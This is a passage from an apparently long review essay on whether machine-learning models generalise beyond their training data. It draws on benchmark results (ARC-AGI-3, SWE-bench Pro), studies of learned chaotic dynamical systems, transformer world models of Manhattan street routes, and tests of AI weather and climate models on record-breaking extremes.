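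The benchmark does not meet every condition in the prediction. Developers could train models on the 25 public environments and on similar games, which would bring the training distribution closer to the hidden games. The hidden set is also not continuously renewed. ARC Prize says that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

SWE-bench Pro tests a more practical skill, fixing reported problems in real software. Landgrebe and Smith cite it because models had scored above 70 percent on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but some of its solutions had leaked into training data. On SWE-bench Pro, leading models scored only about 23 percent at its release. They warn that part of the gap reflects harder tasks. They also say the 23 percent was scored on private commercial code, but Scale Labs reports that figure for the public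 part of the benchmark. On the private part, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8 percent of the tasks.

Both numbers are now out of date:

| Part of SWE-bench Pro | Best or leading score at release | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, run by Scale | 23.3% (GPT-5) | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1, November 2026) |
| Private commercial code, run by Scale | 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 47.1% (Claude Opus 4.6, June 2026) |

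The later public score comes from the software vendor Morph (2026) and the later private one from a leaderboard page by Wombatech. Morph also lists a developer-reported 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but developers choose the software that runs their models, so this number is not comparable with Scale's. The private result matters most because models are much less likely to have seen the code. Memorised solutions do not easily explain a rise from 17.8 to 47.1 percent, though some of it may come from better supporting software.

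Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will perform after the distribution shifts. A high score cannot prove this, but they also expect failure on suitable held-out tests to be evidence against machine intelligence, and that is possible only if success would be evidence for it. The 2026 results therefore weaken the claim that machines cannot handle tasks missing from their training data, at least for games with learnable rules and for software repairs.

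The ARC-AGI-3 results also show that steps 2 to 5 of the argument assume the model is a fixed function that must have seen the right cases in advance. A model playing an unfamiliar game learns the rules while it plays, so its training data need not contain them. Learning during use requires that the rules stay the same long enough for the model to discover them, that feedback arrive in time, and that early mistakes be tolerable. A short game with fixed rules meets all three conditions. Other tasks may not. A courier that learns about snow in January has already delivered some parcels late, and a model that approves thirty-year loans may not get feedback on which of them fail for decades.

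SWE-bench Pro has a similar limit. Each task is a single repair to one version of a program, checked by existing tests. A model's score does not measure whether years of such repairs will leave a company's software easy to maintain, or how well the same model would handle the tools programmers will use in 2036.

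## Experiments on simulated systems whose long-run behaviour is known

Researchers who study simulated systems can test a model against a system's long-run behaviour, whereas nobody can test today how a model will handle the software of 2036. They write down the system's equations, take a short record for training and testing, and then run the equations for as long as they like. They can also start the system from any state, including states that the record never reached.

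Experiments on simulated systems can also measure how much of the mismatch between a learned model and the true system is due to chance. *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63* (2026) requires several long-run statistics of a learned model to fall within the range of 50 independent runs of the true system. It then scores 50 fresh runs of the true system as if they were models, to find how often a perfect model would fail.

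An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into and does not leave. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two starting states grows, or shrinks if the exponent is negative. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, the attractor is the bottom, the basin is the whole bowl, and the exponents are negative because marbles released in different places end up together. A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds but has a positive exponent.

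### A low test error with the wrong long-run behaviour

The standard chaotic example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of air rising and sinking:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state loops around one wing of a butterfly-shaped attractor, then switches to the other wing at irregular times. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so a tiny difference between two states grows about 2.5-fold in each unit of time, and an error of one part in a million grows to the size of the attractor after about 15 units. With that initial error, no model can predict the state much further ahead. But almost every starting state leads to the same long-run statistics, such as the share of time spent in each region, and a good model should reproduce them when it runs forward on its own output.

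In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) tested whether a low held-out error guarantees that a learned model reproduces a system's long-run behaviour. They trained neural networks on 10,000 points along one path of the Lorenz system, spaced 0.01 time units apart. Each network learned how fast and in what direction the system changes at each state, and a numerical solver used this to compute successive states. On 8,000 test points, a plain fully connected network had an average relative error below 5 percent.

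When run forward from a random starting state, this network produced a path unlike almost any path of the real system. The mismatch, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other), was 18.97. The attractor is only about 40 units wide in the x direction.

They then trained networks to match the derivatives of the true rule as well as its values. The derivatives describe how the next state changes when the present state is nudged slightly in each direction. The same kind of network now came within 0.68 of the true distribution, and its error in the Lyapunov exponents fell from 9.70 to 0.012. Two other kinds of network also improved:

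| Kind of network | Distance from true distribution, values only | Distance, values and derivatives | Lyapunov error, values only | Lyapunov error, values and derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The residual network trained on values alone had a fairly accurate long-run distribution but very inaccurate Lyapunov exponents, so neither measure can replace the other. Park and colleagues plotted the exponents for a model trained on values. The positive exponent was roughly right, and the error was mainly in the negative one, which describes how fast nearby states fall back onto the attractor.

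A test that compares only values can miss errors in the derivatives, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 10. In a dynamical system, the slopes determine whether neighbouring paths draw together or move apart.

The same thing happened in a much larger system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models turbulent waves and has 127 variables in the version Park and colleagues used. Their best model trained on values alone matched only 2 of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10 percent, while the best model trained on both values and derivatives matched more than half.

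### Shadowing, and paths that almost never occur

Park and colleagues explain these results with the theory of shadowing. When a model runs forward, each step differs slightly from the one the true system would take. In a chaotic system, the model's path soon separates from the true path that starts from the same state. However, a true path that starts from a slightly different state may stay close to, or "shadow", the model's path throughout.

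A classical theorem guarantees a shadowing path for an idealised class of chaotic systems if the model's errors in both values and derivatives stay small along its run. A model trained only on values may have large derivative errors, and then the theorem does not apply.

Even when a shadowing path exists, it may be one that the real system almost never takes. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. From almost every starting number, the results spread evenly over the interval in the long run. If a computer stores each number with 50 binary digits, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and adds a zero at the right-hand end. The computer makes no error at any step, but after at most 50 steps the number is zero and stays there. It has followed a true path of the rule exactly, but a number picked at random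 has zero probability of starting a path that reaches zero.

*On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (2020) shows that these untypical paths should not be ignored just because their starting states have zero probability. The probability that such a path shadows a model's path can be 100 percent. The shadowing path's starting state depends on the model's errors, so it is not a random draw.

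Park and colleagues therefore add a condition to their theorem. If the errors in values and derivatives stay small along the model's run, and the shadowing path is typical with high probability, the model's long-run distribution is close to the true one. They also tested a system that breaks the condition, a modified tent map (a simple chaotic rule for updating a single number). Models trained on its values and derivatives learned both accurately but still got the long-run distribution and the Lyapunov exponents wrong.

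Whether shadowing paths are typical depends on the true system, so a developer cannot settle the question by improving the model's test score. The theorem also assumes that the system belongs to the idealised class. Most systems in the experiments fall outside that class, but matching derivatives usually worked anyway.

### Training for long-run statistics

Developers who have only recorded data do not know the true derivatives, so several groups have instead added a second term to the training loss that penalises a model when its long-run statistics differ from those in the data. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) explains why simply training on longer forecasts is unsuitable: in a chaotic system, a model with qualitatively correct dynamics can still have large errors at each time step.

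Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, tried two versions of this loss term. In the first, an expert chooses summary statistics, and the loss measures how far their distribution in the model's output is from their distribution in the data. In the second, a separate network learns to recognise whether two stretches of data come from the same path, and the loss compares the model's output with the data using the features this network has learned. They tested both versions on Lorenz-96, a ring of linked variables that researchers use as a toy model of the atmosphere, with random noise added to the data.

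With noise at 10 percent of the signal's natural variation, the expert's statistics reduced the median error in the long-run distribution from 0.056 to 0.029 but increased the error in the largest Lyapunov exponent from 0.013 to 0.050. With 30 percent noise, they reduced both errors, from 0.215 to 0.057 for the distribution and from 0.440 to 0.084 for the exponent.

*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the trade-off between short-term accuracy and long-run behaviour most clearly. It reduces a large forecasting model to a version with two adjustable numbers. In this version, the setting that gives the best short-term predictions differs from the one that best reproduces the system's long-run behaviour, so a developer who chooses settings by next-step error will miss the second.

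Matching the long-run distribution is not enough either. A program that outputs random states from the record would match the distribution but could not forecast, so Jiang and colleagues kept the ordinary prediction error in their loss. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) describes a less obvious problem in a learned model of the Lorenz system. The model accurately reproduced the distribution on the attractor, but it also had a false attractor, a single point where some runs stopped permanently. The researchers found this point by starting 1,000 runs from states spread over a region far larger than the attractor. Runs that started close to the true attractor gave stable forecasts.

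Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, estimate local behaviour from the recorded data. For each recorded state, their method finds nearby recorded states and looks up the states that followed them. It then penalises the model for moving or stretching these points differently from the recorded data. The method leaves out the closest neighbours because measurement noise hides how such small distances change.

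They compared the new method with ordinary training and with DySLIM, an earlier method that matches the long-run distribution as a whole. The tests used three chaotic systems with noise of 1, 5 and 10 percent. The new method gave the most accurate derivatives in every setting, while DySLIM did slightly better on long-run statistics. At higher noise, both methods outperformed ordinary training at short-term forecasting and at reproducing long-run behaviour.

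At low noise, however, ordinary training also reproduced the attractors and gave competitive short-term forecasts, so the failure that Park and colleagues found does not always occur. The results may differ partly because Ko and colleagues trained on ten-step forecasts from 50 separate paths, whereas Park and colleagues trained on single steps along one path.

### When the record misses a whole basin

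The Lorenz system, with the usual settings, has one chaotic attractor that almost every path reaches, so a single long record can represent it well. In *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, Levine and Stuart (2021) proved that, for ergodic systems and a simple class of models, the gap between a model's error on the training record and its true risk is bounded by a quantity that shrinks with the square root of the record's length. Park and colleagues' training data covered more than a hundred loops around the attractor, so their models did not fail because part of it was missing from the data, and the test score left out the errors that mattered in the long run.

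A system with several attractors can fail in another way, because a record that starts in one basin never enters the others. A marble rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys is an example. Physicists describe it with the Duffing equations, here with one common choice of numbers:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

The position is x and the speed is y. Almost every path ends at rest at either x ≈ −3.16 or x ≈ 3.16.

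*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model can learn about one basin from data in another. The paper proposes two measures of error over the whole state space. The topological error is the share of starting states that lead the model to the wrong kind of long-run behaviour, judged by its Lyapunov exponents and by where it settles. The statistical error is the distance between the model's long-run distribution and the true one, summed over all starting states.

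They proved that if a model fails to reproduce one attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. For example, if the missed basin takes up 40 percent of the state space and the model is right everywhere else, its topological error is 40 percent. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which give every starting state equal weight. In practice, the harm from missing a basin depends on how often the system visits it. If nothing ever pushes the marble over the hill, a model that is wrong about the other valley does no harm. In the two-regime example, by contrast, the process was certain to leave regime A eventually.

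A second theorem concerns flexible models that assume nothing about the form of the equations. Göring and colleagues proved that infinitely many such models reproduce the observed basin perfectly but have at least a fixed amount of error elsewhere. This is possible because, in the marble example, changing the equations in the unvisited region doesn't affect any recorded path. The result holds whatever training loss the developers use.

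The theorem shows that bad models can fit the data, but not that training will produce them, so Göring and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained three widely used kinds of model, 50 times each, on four paths from one basin of the Duffing system. The models reproduced the training paths but failed to generalise to the other basin, and more data from the same basin did not help. When the data came from both basins, a larger sample quickly led to models that were right everywhere, so the models were flexible enough to represent both basins.

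In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 models already accurate in both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in the observed basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about 20-fold. A held-out set from the observed basin would not have revealed this increase. They traced it to the training process. Without data from the second basin, there are fewer directions in which changing the model's parameters raises the training loss, so training can move the model away from a correct solution.

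Knowledge of the equations' form can make up for the missing data. SINDy, a method that builds equations from a list of candidate terms, learned both Duffing basins from data in one of them when the list included the cubic term x³. The same few coefficients govern both basins, so data from one is enough to estimate them. When Göring and colleagues removed the cubic term, the resulting equations were at best accurate only near the training data.

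Even with the right list, the recorded path has to be varied enough. For instance, if every recorded state lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations doesn't change their values at any recorded state. Göring and colleagues' theorem on such methods therefore requires a path that does not satisfy an equation of this kind.

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, found that a model can sometimes succeed without such a list. They used reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network transforms the data and training adjusts only the output layer. They trained the model on ten Duffing paths that all ended at the same resting point, then gave it the first ten observations of each new path. The model correctly predicted that a second resting point existed and where it was. They also report success with a magnetic pendulum, whose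 basins have fractal-like boundaries.

This does not contradict the theorem, which allows some models to be right about an unseen basin. The Duffing system may also be an easy case. Its two valleys are mirror images, and a marble that starts fast enough can roll through the other valley before it settles, so paths from one basin may still contain information about both valleys. Norton and colleagues say that models without explicit assumptions can have subtle built-in tendencies. Data from one basin are not enough to determine whether those tendencies suit a new system.

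Researchers are also trying to predict how a system behaves when changing conditions push it past a tipping point. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) call prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved". They report accurate predictions across tipping points after changing their models' structure to suit typical physical systems. As with SINDy, the extra information comes from an assumption about the system.

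### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A street map is another system that researchers know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way street segments. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a list of turns, such as north, then east. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far.

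One training set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks through the streets. No pair of start and destination appeared in both the training and the test data. On the test data, nearly 100 percent of each model's predicted next turns were legal. Between 96 and 99 percent of complete routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

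Vafa and colleagues then tested whether each model's predictions were consistent with any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, the model trained on random walks got 0.50, the one trained on shortest routes 0.10, and the one trained on altered distances 0.05. The researchers also reconstructed a map from routes that the random-walk model generated, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's own errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

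A next-turn score can hide such problems because many positions allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-move predictions has fully recovered the rules, but they also show that a program can score almost perfectly without learning anything about the position. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks any column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, since columns fill up only near the end.

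The weakness had practical consequences when drivers had to leave the planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough room to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
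| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A harsher test replaced turns with the legal turn that the model rated lowest. With 1 percent of turns replaced, 66 percent of the shortest-route model's routes stayed valid. Its training routes had about 38 turns on average, so roughly a third of routes of that length would have had at least one turn replaced. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that one replaced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

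Much of the difference between the models probably comes from their training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so they include no examples of recovering from one, while random walks include many. The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and had about 30 times as many training routes. But size alone does not explain its success, since the model trained on altered distances was just as large, had 31 million training routes, and also failed.

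Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the random-walk model had learned an incoherent map. They examined its internal activity instead of its output and found accurate representations of nearly all the intersections. From these they could work out where a legal move would lead in 89 percent of cases. They think illegal turns happen when the internal signal for the car's current position becomes weak and noisy, so that the signal for another intersection interferes. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

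The signal was weakest when the car had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1 percent of states in data like the training set, but 5.4 percent in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. If this account is right, the map drawn from the model's routes poorly represents what the model had learned. Even so, the high held-out score did not reliably indicate how the model would perform on the new routes, because the states in which it failed were too rare in the held-out data to affect the score.

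### Better maps with the same next-turn score

Later work improved these models without changing their next-turn score. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks but added a task in which a small helper network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next turn. This rewards the transformer for keeping everything relevant about the route so far in a compact summary, instead of looking up earlier turns each time.

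They compared this method, called NextLat, with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several turns ahead. The detour test replaced 75 percent of turns with random legal ones:

| What the model learned to predict | Legal next turns | Valid routes without detours | Consistency score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns, separately | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
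| Several turns, jointly | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next internal state (NextLat) | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The map reconstructed from NextLat's routes still had false streets, but they were few and mostly local. Some of the progress since 2024 came from longer training. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once because performance was still improving after the first pass. Their ordinary model also did better than the original one on consistency and detours. The next-turn score had been close to 100 percent from the start, so it could not show this improvement.

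The consistency score is an imperfect guide to how a model handles detours, so a developer who needs a model that can handle them has to test it on them directly. The model that predicted several turns jointly had by far the lowest consistency, yet it handled detours slightly better than the ordinary model. Predicting several turns separately raised the share of valid routes under detours by ten points without improving consistency. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which tested a smaller transformer and much rarer detours, reports that predicting several turns ahead improved both measures.

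## Weather and climate models tested on events absent from training

Weather forecasting allows similar tests on a real system. Forecasters have decades of records, and they can check predictions against new weather every day. The climate is also moving away from the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. AI models can also be compared with the physical models meteorologists have long used, which calculate the motion of the atmosphere from equations. If a physical model predicts a storm that an AI model with the same information misses, the miss can't be explained by the storm being unpredictable.

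Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeat the step to forecast further. They perform very well on held-out data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and cites two such results. The AI model GraphCast beat the main physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. A later model, GenCast, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

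AI models are not fully independent of physical models, which supply their training data and usually their starting conditions (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026).

### Strong cyclones removed from the training data

The most direct test is to remove one kind of event from the training data and then have the model forecast it. Researchers had already done this with part of the Lorenz attractor. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did it with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no cyclones of Category 3 or above (on a wind-speed scale of 1 to 5), and others lacked those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the versions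 on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All versions predicted global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so training on weaker storms was not enough. The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean had some skill on Category 5 storms there. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can use what it learns from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another.

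This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers controlled what was missing from training. It also shows how little a global score depends on rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that cyclones of any strength occupy only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors are about the same size everywhere and then double at those points alone, its global average error rises by only half a percent, so the global score would hardly reflect the failure even on a test set full of strong cyclones.

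FourCastNet is an early model, and other designs may do better. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates sequences of rainfall maps. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm records from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and had the model generate 32 versions of each. Many of the generated storms lay beyond the boundary that separated the withheld storms from the training data. However, the developers specified each time that the storm belonged to an extreme type, so the experiment did not test whether StormGen could predict which storms would become so extreme.

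### Record rain in Dubai

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to ERA5, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours across a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 millimetres eight days ahead.

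Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model could do this. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker rain around Dubai and extends the pattern to heavier rain. In translocation, it learns from storms of the same type elsewhere that were at least as heavy. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, with up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The storm's rainfall was unprecedented for Dubai but well within the range of the training data from other places.

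To find out which explanation was right, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data. They left the records around Dubai unchanged but capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres. The retrained model forecast only slightly more than 30 millimetres for Dubai. It still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global scores hardly changed. The researchers take this as causal evidence for translocation.

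The experiment leaves some doubt, because capping the rain hides the heavy storms but also trains the model to predict 30 millimetres in conditions that really produce 60 or 100. GraphCast shares many of its internal parameters across regions, so even a model that could extrapolate from weak storms might have learned this false limit and applied it to Dubai. Deleting the heavy storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would better distinguish an inability to extrapolate from a learned limit, but retraining GraphCast from scratch required too much compute.

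Sun and colleagues also examined the five heaviest comparable storms in the test years. Each brought at least 90 millimetres of rain, and GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, even though the training data included heavier storms. They argue that a model that struggles with rare events within its training range is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. Such shortfalls also have causes other than rarity. A third AI model, FuXi, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead, although the storm was equally rare in both cases. The researchers attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing: when the exact location of heavy rain is uncertain, training for a low average error favours forecasts that spread the rain out.

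### Records for heat, cold and wind

A single storm is weak evidence of how often AI models fail. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke its record for that month since 1979. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Many of these cases come from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm, so there are far fewer independent events.

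Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. On record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all of them at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues infer a "structural extrapolation problem". HRES was even more accurate than a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

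Van Velthoven and colleagues object that an excellent forecast could show the same pattern of underestimates. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 40, because that is the best single forecast over all such days. But whenever the record is broken, this forecast is 2 degrees too low. The shortfall is larger if we look only at the most extreme outcomes.

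The objection explains why the AI forecasts were too low, but not why HRES did better. In the example, a single physical run would give either 38 or 42. If it had no better information than the AI model, it would be exactly right on half of the record days and 4 degrees too low on the other half. Its root mean square error would be 2.8 degrees, which is worse than the AI model's 2 degrees. HRES must therefore have had either better information about the record days or some advantage in the scoring.

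For temperature, the result depended on which reference data the forecasts were checked against. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all the models. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors when the reference was ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when it was ECMWF's analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that the AI models are weak at forecasting values beyond the record is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

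Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat records in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. The gap was smaller when weather station measurements were used, with 62 to 63 percent of records hotter than the whole physical ensemble and 50 to 52 percent hotter than the AI ensembles.

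Many of the physical ensemble's misses occurred because its members were too similar and often too cool. A routine statistical correction reduced the miss rate from 39–45 percent to 9–16 percent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The AI models still scored better at predicting the probability of a record.

Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so its training data may have included some of these temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same test year but defined records relative to 1979 to 2021. All four of their AI ensembles still beat the physical one on heat and cold records, with ERA5 as the reference. Results for wind were mixed.

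They also found that, for heat records two days ahead, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain over the physical ensemble came from cases in which no record fell and WeatherNext 2 had assigned a lower probability to one. When a record did fall, its forecasts were about 3 percent worse than the physical ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful to people who issue warnings, but they are weak evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

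Cold records provide better evidence. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined temperatures that broke the old record by more than two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's coldest reading. When such temperatures occurred, all four AI ensembles had smaller errors than the physical ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half the physical ensemble's. There were only 203 such cases, many probably from the same cold spells, and only 28 comparable cases for heat.

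### Why cyclone forecasts can be good anyway

Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They measured how much probability each forecast gave to where the cyclone went. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90 percent of the storms they could score, and GenCast did so on 78 percent. In 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did so on 68 percent, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58 percent.

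The 2025 models also beat the physical ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe, so their good global scores did not hide a general failure around cyclones. But both models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average peak wind stayed within 10 percent of the reference. The track scores leave out 31 of the 178 storms because too few ensemble members contained an identifiable cyclone. The test included only storms that occurred, so it does not count false alarms.

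These results are compatible with the failure of the retrained FourCastNet. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that reached at least hurricane strength, and the models' training data contained decades of such storms. Sun and colleagues had removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. A new cyclone differs in its details from earlier ones, but a model trained on many strong cyclones does not need to extrapolate as the retrained FourCastNet did.

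Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and AI models predict these well. A cyclone's intensity is measured by its peak winds, which occur in a small area near the centre and are underestimated in the ERA5 training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data. It predicted intensity better than specialised regional physical models, despite using much coarser input data. This suggests that earlier AI models predicted intensity poorly partly because their training data recorded it badly.

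*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

In December 2022, a record cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 degrees Celsius in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's timing and location three to four days ahead better than operational physical models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. The researchers who studied the event suspect that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move, which would help them predict this front's fairly ordinary speed but not its unusually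 sharp temperature contrast.

### Climate emulators over decades

A weather model starts each forecast from new observations, but a climate emulator runs for years on its own output, so it has to reproduce slow changes that it was never directly trained to predict. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) tests two emulators trained on forecasts of a few hours to a few days. ACE2 is purely an AI model, while NeuralGCM calculates large-scale motion from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest.

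The researchers ran each emulator 37 times and compared its regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90 percent of the runs. Both emulators captured the warming high above the tropics, which physical climate models exaggerate, and the rapid warming of the Arctic. Both underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States, and neither captured the drying there. ACE2 did capture a drying trend in southern South America that the physical models missed.

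This was a fairly easy test of long-run behaviour. The researchers supplied the observed sea temperatures and sea ice throughout, which gave the emulators much of the warming in advance. NeuralGCM had also trained on every year of the test period, and ACE2 on every year except 1996 to 2010.

Rucker and colleagues stress that their results do not show how the emulators would respond to a climate outside the training range. A harder experiment raises the sea temperature by 2 to 4 degrees and compares the emulator's response with that of a physical model. No observations exist for such a climate, so a disagreement does not by itself show which model is wrong. Physical models also have errors, such as the exaggerated warming above the tropics.

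An earlier experiment with weather models found a failure that is hard to attribute to the reference. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated a 2017 California storm under past and future climates. The difference between the present and the warmer future persisted in the physical model, but two of the AI models lost almost all of it within 24 hours. A model that drifts back so quickly towards the climate it was trained on cannot be used to study a warmer one, even if it forecasts today's weather well.

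An emulator can also get rare events wrong when the climate does not change. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a relatively simple physical climate model run with a constant climate. Because PlaSim needs little computing power, they could use it to simulate 50,000 summers and count how often heatwaves of each strength occurred. They then simulated the same number of summers with the emulator.

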